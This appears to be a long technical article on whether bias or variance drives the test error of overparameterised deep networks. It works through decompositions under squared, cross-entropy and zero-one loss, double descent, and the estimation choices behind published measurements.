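# Bias or variance: which drives the test error of overparameterised deep networks

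## What are bias and variance in a trained neural network, and what would it mean for one to dominate?

Bias and variance are two parts of the error that a trained neural network makes on new data. Training the same network many times and comparing the copies reveals both. Each copy starts from different random numbers and is trained on examples in a different order, and perhaps on a different sample of them. Given a test photograph of a cat, three copies might put the probability of "cat" at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Bias measures how far their average, 0.7, is from the correct answer, 1, and variance measures how widely the copies scatter around that average.

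The distinction matters because bias and variance need different remedies. Averaging several trained copies of a network reduces variance, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all the copies share, which call for a better network, better data or better training. Statisticians have long taught that making a model more flexible lowers its bias but raises its variance, so a medium-sized model does best. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces this idea back at least to 1952 and finds it in many of the standard textbooks. Large neural networks do not follow this pattern in any simple way. Since about 2018, several groups have measured bias and variance directly to see which is responsible for the error, and their answers look contradictory.

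### The networks and the datasets

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier is a network that takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. The training set is the collection of images used for this, each labelled with its class, and one pass through it is an epoch. The test error is the average loss on images not used in training.

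An overparameterised network has enough parameters to fit its whole training set, including any wrong labels. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule of thumb that this takes about as many parameters as the number of training examples multiplied by the number of classes.

Most of the measurements discussed here come from VGG and ResNet, two convolutional network designs from the mid-2010s. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and their width is the number of filters in each layer. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers. ResNet also has shortcuts that add the input of a few layers to their output, which makes much deeper networks trainable. The number in a name like ResNet18 is the number of layers.

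Five collections of labelled images recur. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of houses. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has as many images but 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. ImageNet has about a million photographs in about a thousand classes.

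Fitting all of CIFAR-10 takes about 500,000 parameters by the rule of thumb, and an ordinary ResNet18 has around 11 million. ImageNet would take about a billion, which is more than many of the networks people were training on it in 2018 had. So a deep network is not always overparameterised, and a result from CIFAR-10 may not hold on ImageNet.

### Splitting the squared error

Take one test image and one class. Let t be the right value, 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 if it does not, and let f be the value that one trained copy predicts. Because training is partly random, f is random too. Let m be the average of f over all the copies one could train. This is the central prediction. Squared loss scores a copy by (t − f)², and the question is what that score comes to on average. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, introduced the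 machine learning community to the answer. Their derivation begins by adding and subtracting m:

t − f = (t − m) + (m − f)

Squaring both sides gives three terms:

(t − f)² = (t − m)² + 2(t − m)(m − f) + (m − f)²

Now average over the copies, writing E for that average. The first term has nothing random in it and stays as it is. In the middle term the factor 2(t − m) is not random either, so it moves out in front:

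E[(t − f)²] = (t − m)² + 2(t − m) · E[m − f] + E[(m − f)²]

But E[m − f] equals m − E[f], and E[f] is m by definition. The middle term is therefore zero, however far m lies from t, and this remains:

E[(t − f)²] = (t − m)² + E[(m − f)²]

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Papers on neural networks often call the squared bias just "the bias". For a classifier with ten classes, one does the same calculation for each class, adds the ten results, and averages over the test images.

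The cross term vanishes because m is the ordinary mean of the copies' predictions, so their deviations from it average to zero. Other losses require a different kind of central prediction, and for some of them the error is no longer a simple sum of the bias and variance terms.

In the cat photograph example, the true value is 1 and the predictions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose for simplicity that these three copies are the only ones. The central prediction is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09. The copies deviate from 0.7 by 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the variance, which is the average of the squared deviations, is 0.0267. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.1167, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. The cross terms cancel, since they are −0.12 for the first copy, 0 for the second and +0.12 for the third. The variance share, meaning variance divided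 by the sum of squared bias and variance, is 23%.

### When the label itself is uncertain

So far t has been a fixed right answer, and some images do not have one. Suppose the photograph is blurred, and nine people in ten would label it a cat while the tenth would not. The label y is then random as well, with an average r of 0.9. Adding and subtracting r works just as before, since the label of a test image has no connection with the accidents of training, and the error now has three parts:

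E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − r)²] + (r − m)² + E[(m − f)²]

The new first part is the noise. No network can remove it, because every label is 0 or 1, so even a perfect prediction of 0.9 differs from every label. In the example, the noise is 0.09, the squared bias is now 0.04 (the square of 0.9 − 0.7), and the variance is still 0.0267.

Separating noise from bias requires knowing r, which means having many labels for the same image, but the standard image datasets provide only one. Geman and colleagues faced this problem with handwritten digits and used the recorded class in place of the unknown average. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, do the same and acknowledge that this assumes noiseless labels. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, define bias against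 the label from the start. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, treat the label as the truth and leave out the noise term.

This convention is reasonable, but it adds any ambiguity in the test labels to the measured bias. Over many images like the blurred cat, comparing the central prediction with single labels gives an average "bias" of 0.13, which is the real squared bias of 0.04 plus the noise of 0.09. The variance is unchanged. A published bias under squared loss is therefore best read as an upper limit on the real one.

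Label noise is different from the noise term in the test error. Researchers often replace a given percentage of the training labels with random ones, to see how bad data affects a network, and leave the test labels unchanged. The random labels then affect the test error only by changing what the copies learn, so their effect is part of the bias and the variance and adds nothing to the noise term.

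### The claim of 1992 and what became of it

The two terms in the decomposition add up, but this does not imply that one must rise when the other falls. The claim that they trade off in neural networks comes from Geman and colleagues, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They reasoned that a machine versatile enough to approximate many functions must also be sensitive to the quirks of the examples it learns from. For a network with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output), they expected bias to fall and variance to rise as the layer grew.

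Geman and colleagues tested this on two kinds of data. In the artificial task, networks classified points as above or below a wavy line. For each size from 1 to 15 hidden units, the researchers trained a network on each of 100 separate training sets of 100 points. When they blurred the boundary, so that points near the line could fall in either class, bias fell and variance rose with network size, as in the textbook account, and the network with a single hidden unit did best. With five hidden units, the variance was about 0.13 and the bias 0.05. With a sharp boundary, the 15-unit network did best.

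The second task used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, made harder by flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. They trained networks of up to 24 hidden units on 200 digits at a time and stopped each at the point of lowest total error. Bias fell as the networks grew, but variance dipped among the largest ones. They maintained that the basic trend was as expected and attributed the dip to convergence problems and perhaps to early stopping.

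Neal and colleagues went back to these results a quarter of a century later and concluded that the network experiments do not support the claim. In Neal's fuller reading, the variance on digits declines over roughly the last two thirds of the plotted range, and on the sharp-boundary task it is already declining between 7 and 15 hidden units. That seems right for those two experiments. It is too harsh on the third, the blurred boundary, where the trade-off did appear. (Nobody disputes the 1992 results for simpler methods, such as predicting from the nearest training examples, where it is plain to see.)

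The split may arise because most of the digit networks were overparameterised and the networks on the artificial task were not. By the rule of thumb for overparameterised networks, fitting 200 digits in ten classes takes about 2,000 parameters. A network of the 1992 design passes that number between seven and eight hidden units, which is about where variance starts to fall. The largest network on the artificial task had only 61 parameters for its 100 points. Overparameterisation cannot fully explain the split, since training on the digits stopped early and the sharp-boundary networks show falling variance while still small. But the parameter counts suggest that the 1992 experiments had reached network sizes at which the old bias-variance rule stops working.

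When Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance in neural networks, they knew of no other published measurement since 1992. They trained networks with one hidden layer, at many widths, on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and found that both bias and variance can fall as the layer widens. This held even when they trained on only 100 MNIST digits.

### Double descent

Over the same years, other researchers studied total test error and found that, as a model grows, the error falls and then rises, as the trade-off predicts, but then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this double descent. The error peaks near what they call the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit its training set exactly. In one experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits in ten classes. The threshold was 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, and the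 test error fell again beyond it.

Belkin and colleagues explain the hump in test error by the number of ways a model can fit all the training examples. At the threshold there is barely one way, and that fit may be contorted. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and the usual training methods seem to find a smooth one. This explanation suggests that the hump comes from variance, since a contorted fit ought to change a great deal when the examples change. But Belkin and colleagues measured only the total test error, so their results do not show whether the hump is in the bias or the variance.

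Double descent was observed before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work from as early as 1989. It is not peculiar to deep networks, since *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows the curve for both a ResNet18 and a simple linear model. The demonstration on modern deep networks came later, and *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) credits it to Nakkiran and colleagues in 2019. That demonstration added a second version of the phenomenon. In model-wise double descent, the error falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger, while the epoch-wise version follows the same pattern during the training of a network of fixed size. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces a typical demonstration, which trains ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise for up to 4,000 epochs.

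Neither the label noise nor the length of that training is typical of practice, and double descent now looks less central than it did in 2019. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that one should not expect double descent in a suitably regularised network, meaning one whose training discourages extreme fits, for instance by stopping early. It is also generally absent from studies of how error changes with size in language models and in vision transformers, which are image networks built on the same architecture. It remains a good test case for theories of bias and variance, because one of the two terms has to account for the rise and second fall in error.

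### Three meanings of "dominates"

Yang and colleagues measured ResNet and VGG networks of increasing width and found that bias was typically larger than variance. Zhang and colleagues tracked networks from the same two families as they trained on data with some wrong labels, and concluded that variance "dominates" the epoch-wise double descent of the test error.

These statements don't conflict, because they use "dominates" in different senses. Yang and colleagues are talking about level, meaning which term makes up more of the error at a given width. The variance share at that width is enough to answer this, and a share below one half means that bias is the larger term. Zhang and colleagues are talking about change, meaning which term moves when the error moves, and answering that requires a whole curve.

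Both can be right about the same network. Suppose the bias stays at 0.30 throughout training while the variance rises from 0.02 to 0.08 and then falls to 0.03. The test error then rises from 0.32 to 0.38 and falls to 0.33. Bias accounts for about 79% or more of the error throughout, but the entire rise and fall comes from variance.

Ambiguous test labels add noise to the measured bias. This noise depends only on the test images, so under squared loss it is the same at every width and epoch. It can make bias appear larger than variance, but it cancels when comparing one epoch with another.

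The two findings are compatible, but one or both could still be wrong. Yang and colleagues mainly used squared loss and clean labels, while Zhang and colleagues trained networks with label noise and decomposed the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Some of the disagreement may come from these choices rather than from terminology.

The third meaning, remedy, is how much of the error goes away when one averages the predictions of several retrained networks, known together as an ensemble. For the cat photograph, averaging all three copies gives 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09, compared with an average of 0.1167 for a single copy. The ensemble has removed the variance and left the bias. In general, under squared loss, an ensemble of M independently trained copies has an expected error equal to the bias plus 1/M of the variance. A large enough ensemble therefore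 removes practically all the variance, so remedy and level give the same answer.

The bias-variance formula assumes that every copy of the network is trained on a fresh training set. Someone with a single dataset usually trains all the copies on it and changes only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Averaging the copies doesn't remove any error they share because they learned from the same data. An ensemble can therefore remove only a little of the variance, even when the formula attributes most of the error to it.

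## How are bias and variance measured when there is only one dataset?

The bias-variance formula requires a fresh training set for each copy of the network, but CIFAR-10 has only one, and researchers can't collect more like it. They have to make several training sets from that one, and how they do this affects the bias and variance they measure.

### Making many training sets out of one

Neal and colleagues used the bootstrap. They made 50 new training sets, called bootstrap replicates, each by drawing examples at random with replacement from the original training set until the new set was as large as the original. For each network width, they trained one network on each replicate. The chance that n draws from n examples all miss a given example is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% when n is large, so each replicate holds about 63% of the distinct examples. For CIFAR-10 that is about 31,600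 different images, and any two replicates share about 20,000.

Yang and colleagues split the dataset into non-overlapping parts, mostly two of 25,000 images or five of 10,000, and trained one network on each part. In some experiments they then split the dataset again at random and averaged the results. Their main experiment used three such splits into two parts, so they trained six networks for each width.

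Zhang and colleagues drew five random halves of the training set independently, so any two share about half of their images.

All three methods give each network fewer distinct examples than the full dataset would. Yang and colleagues found that both bias and variance rose as they shrank the training set from 25,000 images to 10,000 and then 2,500. The size of the training set also changes which networks are overparameterised, because fitting 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 images takes only about a fifth as many parameters as fitting all 50,000. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that it is unclear whether to shrink the network along with the training set.

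Overlap between training sets causes a different error, making the measured variance too low and the measured bias too high. Networks that learned from many of the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so their predictions vary less than they would with independent training sets, and the shared mistakes are counted as bias. Disjoint parts avoid this because they contain separate, independently drawn images, which makes them independent training sets. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the right quantities, but for networks trained on half of the data or less.

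With both the bootstrap and random halves, the smaller training set and the overlap each raise the estimated bias, but they have opposite effects on the estimated variance. Gupta and colleagues tested the bootstrap against true values. They split CIFAR-10 into 50 parts of 1,000 images, and separately into 20 parts of 2,500, and trained wide ResNets on them. Because the parts are disjoint, comparing networks across them gives the true bias and variance for training sets of that size. The bootstrap overstated the bias and understated the variance. Retraining on the same images with a different random seed (which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples) produced the same errors, but larger.

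Gupta and colleagues refined the bootstrap by resampling the replicates to estimate how far the first round of resampling had distorted the result. The number of networks this requires grows with the square of the number of replicates. Neal and colleagues used the plain bootstrap, so their variance estimates may be further below the true values.

Zhang and colleagues objected to splitting the dataset into disjoint parts because each part is smaller than the dataset, and to the bootstrap because a replicate has a different distribution from the original data. Random halves are also smaller than the dataset, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that bias and variance might behave differently on the full training set.

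### Correcting for a small number of networks

Even with independent training sets, nobody can train infinitely many networks, so the central prediction m is unknown. The obvious substitute is g, the average prediction of the N trained networks. g is computed from those networks' predictions, so it lies closer to them than m does, and the scatter around g therefore underestimates the scatter around m.

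The size of the error follows from a short calculation. For each network, f − m = (f − g) + (g − m). Square this and add up over the N networks. The cross term vanishes, because the deviations from g add up to zero, and this remains:

Σ(f − m)² = Σ(f − g)² + N(g − m)²

Now take the expected value of each part. Write V for the true variance. The left side is N·V. Averaging N independent networks divides the variance by N, so (g − m)² is V/N on average, and the last term is V. That leaves

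E[Σ(f − g)²] = (N − 1)·V

The naive variance estimate divides the sum by N, which gives on average only (N − 1)/N times the true variance. Yang and colleagues divide by N − 1 instead, which makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average. The naive estimate of the squared bias, (t − g)², is too high by V/N, the same amount by which the naive variance estimate is too low. Yang and colleagues avoid this error by estimating the squared bias as the average loss minus their variance estimate.

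The error matters when there are few networks. Suppose the true squared bias is 0.10 and the true variance 0.05. On average, the naive method then gives these values:

| Number of networks | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 27% |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 33% |
| True values | 0.100 | 0.050 | 33% |

The correction hardly matters for the 50 networks of Neal and colleagues, but leaving it out would have halved the variance estimate of Yang and colleagues, who trained two networks per split of the data.

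The three predictions for the cat photograph, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, illustrate the correction. Their squared deviations from the mean of 0.7 add up to 0.08. If the predictions are a sample from many possible copies, this sum is divided by two rather than three, which gives a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.0267. Subtracting 0.04 from the average loss of 0.1167 gives a squared bias of 0.0767 instead of 0.09. Multiplying the three errors, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, in pairs gives 0.03, 0.05 and 0.15, whose average is also 0.0767. For any number of networks, the corrected squared bias is the average product of the errors of two different networks, so it measures the error that separately trained networks have in common.

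### Other losses and the checks on the estimates

The correction applies only to squared loss, but all the losses used here have the same problem. The central prediction is the one with the smallest average loss to all the copies. When it is computed from only a handful of networks, it fits those networks at least as well as the true central prediction does, so the measured variance is too low on average.

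Zhang and colleagues used zero-one loss, for which the central prediction is the class that most copies choose. They estimated it by the majority vote of their five networks, without a correction. Suppose that 60% of all possible copies would label a photograph of a cat correctly and 40% would label it a dog. The true central prediction is "cat", so the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.4. But "dog" wins a vote among five independent networks 32% of the time, so on average the measured bias is 0.32 and the measured variance is 0.30. This measurement error is much smaller for images on which nearly all copies agree.

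Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a network gives to the right class. Yang and colleagues had no unbiased estimator for this loss, so they checked how much the result depended on the number of networks. They split CIFAR-10 into five parts and repeated this up to four times with new random splits. As they added splits, the measured bias fell and the measured variance rose. They concluded that their estimator overstates the bias and understates the variance, although the shapes of the curves stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar check on CIFAR-100 and needed at least ten disjoint parts before the estimates began to settle.

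For squared loss, Yang and colleagues divided the data into two portions and measured bias and variance separately in each. Averaged over the network widths, the two portions differed by 0.6% in bias and 3% in variance, so chance has little effect on these measurements. The check cannot detect an error that affects both portions equally, such as one caused by training on fewer images.

### Whatever stays fixed counts as bias

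Overlap between training sets is one case of a general rule. Let Z stand for anything that stays the same each time a researcher retrains the network, such as the training set. The law of total variance splits the variance of a prediction in two:

Var(f) = E[Var(f | Z)] + Var(E[f | Z])

The first term on the right is the scatter among copies that share the same Z, averaged over all the values Z could have had. The second is how much the average prediction of such a group would change if Z changed. A researcher who has only one Z can observe the scatter within the group and nothing else. The central prediction is then E[f | Z] instead of m, and the squared bias, again averaged over the possible values of Z, comes to

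E[(t − E[f | Z])²] = (t − m)² + Var(E[f | Z])

The term missing from the variance is counted in the bias instead, and the total error is unchanged. Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, proved that the same holds for a family of losses that includes squared loss and cross-entropy. The amount that moves from variance to bias depends on the loss, but it never moves the other way. For zero-one loss, holding a source of randomness fixed can lower the variance but never raise it, while the bias can rise or fall.

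The rule matters most for ensembles trained on one dataset with only the seed changed. Suppose the true squared bias is 0.10 and the variance is 0.05, of which 0.03 is sampling variance, from drawing a different training set, and 0.02 is seed variance. Changing only the seed counts the sampling variance as bias, which gives a squared bias of 0.13 and a variance of 0.02, so the variance share drops from 33% to 13%. Gupta and colleagues used this method on wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that the bias was larger than the variance. They thought it plausible that the true bias is larger too, but said they could not be certain.

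When the training sets are bootstrap samples or random halves, Z is the original dataset they all come from. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Z also includes the label noise, because they corrupted 20% of the labels once, before drawing the halves. Two networks trained on the same mislabelled image therefore see the same wrong label and may learn the same mistake. This and the uncorrected vote make the measured variance too low. This supports their conclusion that variance drives epoch-wise double descent, since they found the effect even though they underestimated the variance.

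### Fixed and random design

The same rule explains a disagreement between experiments and theory. Statisticians call a repeated experiment a random design if every retraining uses new inputs and labels, and a fixed design if the inputs stay the same and only the random errors in their labels change. The experiments on image classifiers are meant to follow a random design, but much of the early theory of double descent assumed a fixed one.

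Yang and colleagues state in section 2.1 that fixed design has the larger bias and the smaller variance, but in section 5 they state the opposite. Section 2.1 is right, because fixing the inputs makes them part of Z, so any variance they cause becomes bias.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, worked this out exactly for a simple network with one hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights and the hidden weights keep their random starting values. Some theorists had fixed both the inputs and the starting values and let only the label noise vary. Adlam and Pennington showed that the "bias" in those analyses is the true bias plus the variance due to the inputs, the starting values, and the two in combination. If there is no label noise, nothing varies in such an analysis, so the variance is zero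 and the whole test error counts as bias.

This changes the explanation of double descent. In this model, the test error peaks at the interpolation threshold even with clean labels, and under a fixed design that peak counts as bias. When Adlam and Pennington averaged over the inputs and starting values as well, the bias never rose with width, and the peak came entirely from the variance.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proved that for ordinary least squares regression, going from fixed to random inputs increases both bias and variance. This seems to contradict the rule, but their two settings also use different test points. In their fixed setting, the model predicts new labels for its training inputs, whereas in their random setting it predicts at new inputs, which is harder. In the experiments and theory discussed here, the test inputs are new in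 either design, so only the split between bias and variance changes.

Researchers disagree about whether the average should include the starting values. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, blame many of the disagreements in the theory on inconsistent definitions, and they also reject fixed design. But they average only over the training data, because they argue that a network in use has one set of starting values and that averaging over them gives the bias of an ensemble. In a model like Adlam and Pennington's, they find that bias keeps falling as the network grows past the interpolation threshold. If the average in the same model includes the starting values, bias reaches its minimum at the threshold and stays there, so the later improvement comes from variance alone. Neal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues include the starting values, so their bias is the error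 that would remain after averaging over both training sets and seeds.

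## Does the choice of loss decide which term is larger?

The choice of loss can change which term is larger, even when the networks, the data and the sources of randomness being averaged over are the same, because each loss has its own central prediction and therefore its own bias and variance. Researchers usually train image classifiers on cross-entropy, but the classical decomposition uses squared loss, and people quote the classification error, which is the average zero-one loss.

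### Cross-entropy and the geometric mean

For a network that gives the right class y a probability of f(y), the cross-entropy is −ln f(y). To split it, one averages the logarithms of the copies' probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. For each class k, let

G(k) = exp(E[ln f(k)])

This is the geometric mean of the copies' probabilities. Over all the classes these means usually add up to less than 1, so divide each by their sum, Z. The result, m(k) = G(k)/Z, is the central prediction. Taking the logarithm for the right class and rearranging gives

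E[−ln f(y)] = −ln m(y) − ln Z

The left side is the expected loss. On the right, −ln m(y) is the loss of the central prediction, which is the bias, and −ln Z is the variance, which does not involve the label. The variance is never negative, because a geometric mean cannot exceed the ordinary mean and the ordinary means add up to 1, so Z is at most 1. It is zero only when all the copies agree. It also equals the average over the copies of the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ m(k) ln(m(k)/f(k)), a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities.

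For the cat photograph, with predictions of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for "cat" and the remainder for "not cat", the central prediction under cross-entropy loss is 0.734 instead of 0.7. The bias is 0.309 and the variance is 0.076. Variance therefore makes up 20% of the total, compared with 23% under squared loss, so the choice of loss makes little difference when predictions are this moderate.

Heskes derived this decomposition in 1998, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) restates it with a separate noise term for ambiguous labels. It belongs to a family of decompositions for Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is the gap, at one point, between a convex function and its tangent drawn at another point. The function x² gives squared loss, and Σ x ln x gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025),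 first circulated in 2013, gives a self-contained derivation for the whole family. Adlam and colleagues showed that the central prediction is always an ordinary mean on a scale that the loss determines, which is the probability for squared loss and the logarithm of the probability for cross-entropy.

### Zero-one loss and the majority vote

Zero-one loss is not a Bregman divergence, and its decomposition is less tidy. The central prediction is the majority vote, so the bias is 0 if the vote is right and 1 if it is wrong. Let d be the fraction of copies that choose some other class. If the vote is right, exactly those copies are wrong, and the expected error is d. If the vote is wrong, the only copies that can be right are the ones that depart from it. Let r be the fraction of the departing copies that choose the right class. Then

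vote right: error = 0 + d

vote wrong: error = 1 − r·d

Variance adds to the error where the vote is right and reduces it where the vote is wrong. With two classes, r is 1, because any copy that disagrees with a wrong vote must be right. With more classes the reduction is smaller, because a copy can disagree with the vote and still be wrong. Suppose 60% of copies label a cat "dog", 20% "cat" and 20% "truck". Then 40% of copies disagree with the vote (d = 0.4) and half of those are right (r = 0.5), so the error is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8.

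*A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss* (Domingos, 2000) gives a single definition that covers both this case and the classical one. Domingos also published C code for it, *Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss* (2000), which reports a "net variance", the average of the variance terms with their plus or minus signs included.

Because of the sign, the separate averages of bias and variance over a test set need not add up to the error. For this reason, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study of errors in language models, reports the two zero-one terms but does not compute a variance share from them. Zhang and colleagues include the sign in their formula but plot the variance without it, so their variance curve shows how often networks' predictions differ from the vote.

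Other definitions avoid negative contributions, and *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996) proposed one for that reason. However, Heskes (2025) concludes in *Bias-variance decompositions* that for losses such as zero-one loss, either the terms don't add up to the expected loss or the definitions lack properties that a meaningful bias and variance should have.

### One set of predictions, three answers

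Suppose five very confident networks each classify ten test points into two classes. The networks split three to two on every point, and the majority is right on six of the ten. These five networks are the only copies, which keeps the arithmetic exact.

If each network puts probability 1 on its chosen class, the average prediction gives 0.6 to the majority class and 0.4 to the other. Under squared loss, the squared bias, summed over both classes, is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 where the majority is right and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 where it is wrong. The majority is right on six of the ten points, so the squared bias averages 0.48. The variance on every point is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for each class, or 0.48 in total, so the two terms are equal on average.

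Under zero-one loss, the bias is 0 on the six points where the majority vote is right and 1 on the four where it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. On each point, two in five networks disagree with the vote, so the average disagreement is also 0.40. This disagreement raises the error on the six points and lowers it on the four, which gives a net variance of (6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.4)/10, or 0.08. The bias and net variance add up to the classification error of 0.48.

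Cross-entropy is infinite for a network that gives the right class a probability of 0, so this example uses output probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Their geometric mean across networks then gives the majority class a probability of 0.715. The bias is 0.34 on points where the majority is right and 1.25 where it is wrong, for an average of 0.70. The variance is 1.51 on every point.

| Loss | Bias | Variance | Variance share |
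|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.48 | 0.48 | 50% |
| Zero-one (net variance) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 17% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 1.51 | 68% |

Every row of this table uses the same trained networks' votes on the same points. Depending on the loss, bias makes up a large majority of the error, the two terms are tied, or variance makes up a large majority.

### Why sharper outputs raise the cross-entropy variance

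The cross-entropy row depends heavily on the choice of 0.99. If the networks cast the same votes with more or less confidence, the zero-one row stays where it is, but the other two move:

| Probability on the chosen class | Variance share, squared loss | Cross-entropy bias | Cross-entropy variance | Variance share, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 0.67 | 0.49 | 42% |
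| 0.99 | 49% | 0.70 | 1.51 | 68% |
| 0.9999 | 50% | 0.88 | 3.54 | 80% |

Under squared loss, the share levels off at one half. Under cross-entropy, it keeps climbing past one half because the central prediction is a geometric mean. With two classes, averaging logarithms means averaging the log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)). If three networks have log-odds of +4.6 and two have −4.6, the average is +0.92, or a probability of 0.715. If each network instead gives its preferred class a probability of 0.9999, the log-odds are ±9.2, their average is +1.84, and the central prediction for the majority class rises to 0.863. As the outputs sharpen further, this prediction approaches 1, even though the vote is still three to two.

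When the majority is right, the bias therefore shrinks towards zero while the losses of the two networks in the minority keep growing. Variance then makes up 82% of the error at an output of 0.99 and 96% at 0.9999.

When outputs are extremely sharp, a wrong network has a cross-entropy loss of about L, where L is minus the logarithm of the small probability it assigns to the right class, and a right network has a loss of almost zero. The expected cross-entropy is then L times the classification error, or 0.48·L in the example. Its bias approaches 0.08·L and its variance 0.40·L, whereas under zero-one loss the bias is 0.40 and the variance is 0.08. Both losses attribute all the error to variance on the six points where the vote is right. On each of the other four, zero-one loss assigns 1 to bias and subtracts 0.4 for variance, whereas cross-entropy assigns 0.4·L to variance and the remaining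 0.2·L to bias.

So a finding that "variance dominates" under cross-entropy may partly reflect the networks' confidence. This effect may be visible in two sets of measurements by Yang and colleagues. For ResNet34s of increasing width on CIFAR-10, total test loss fell steadily under squared loss, but under cross-entropy it rose and then fell, as it does when the variance is large enough to shape the total. The comparison isn't clean, because the networks tested with cross-entropy were also trained on it, and each saw 10,000 images instead of 25,000.

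Cross-entropy also means that the loss of an ordinary ensemble can fall below the bias. Averaging logarithms over all the copies would give a loss exactly equal to the bias, but ordinary ensembles average probabilities. In the example with outputs of 0.9999, that gives a loss of 0.67, well below the bias of 0.88.

### A ceiling on variance under squared loss

In the table, the variance's share of the squared loss stopped at one half because the variance cannot exceed the squared bias if the average prediction is calibrated. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) proved this in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*.

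Let f now stand for the whole list of class probabilities from one copy, m for the average of these lists, and |f|² for the sum of the squared entries of f, its squared length. The label is a list with a 1 for the right class y and 0 elsewhere. For one image, summed over the classes,

squared bias = 1 − 2m(y) + |m|²

variance = E|f|² − |m|²

Subtracting the second from the first gives

squared bias − variance = (1 − E|f|²) + 2(|m|² − m(y))

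Calibration removes the last bracket, on average over the test images. Collect every case in which the average prediction gives some class a probability q. If the prediction is calibrated, that class is the right one in a fraction q of those cases. Each case therefore contributes q × q, on average, to the mean of m(y), and it contributes q² to the mean of |m|². The two means are equal, and what remains, averaged over the test images, is

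squared bias − variance = 1 − E|f|²

Probabilities that add up to 1 have squares that add up to at most 1, so the right side is never negative. It is zero only if every network puts all its probability on one class. The variance share therefore cannot exceed one half, and it reaches that limit only when the networks are completely confident. The ten-point example reaches it because the average prediction gives the majority class 0.6 and the majority is right 60% of the time. The share is lower for less confident networks. If each network outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.82, and in a calibrated ensemble the squared bias exceeds the variance by 0.18.

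The same identity applies to uncalibrated ensembles. If the average prediction is overconfident, its mean |m|² is above its mean m(y), which increases the amount by which squared bias exceeds variance. Under squared loss, variance can exceed squared bias on a test set only if the average prediction is underconfident on that set. Suppose the majority in the example were right on all ten points. The average prediction would still give the correct class only 0.6. Squared bias would drop to 0.32, and variance would stay at 0.48, which is 60% of the error.

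The ceiling applies only to bias measured before subtracting the noise from ambiguous labels. If the ten points were truly ambiguous, so that 60% of people would choose the majority class for each, the average prediction would be perfect. All 0.48 of the "bias" would then be noise, and better training could remove only the variance.

Cross-entropy has no such upper bound. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely classes and two networks, one of which gives the first class a small probability ε while the other gives it 1 − ε. The average prediction is one half, which is perfectly calibrated. The cross-entropy bias is ln 2, about 0.69, for any ε, but the variance can take any positive value and is 1.61 at ε = 0.01. Under squared loss, the same two networks have a bias of 0.50 and a variance of 0.48 at that ε.

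### Bias and variance image by image

The ceiling concerns averages over many images, but Chen and colleagues also measured bias and variance for each test image separately. They trained their networks on cross-entropy and decomposed the squared loss. Their main example is ResNet-50. They trained 20 copies of it on ImageNet, each with its own initial weights and bootstrap sample of the training set. They trained up to 100 copies for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

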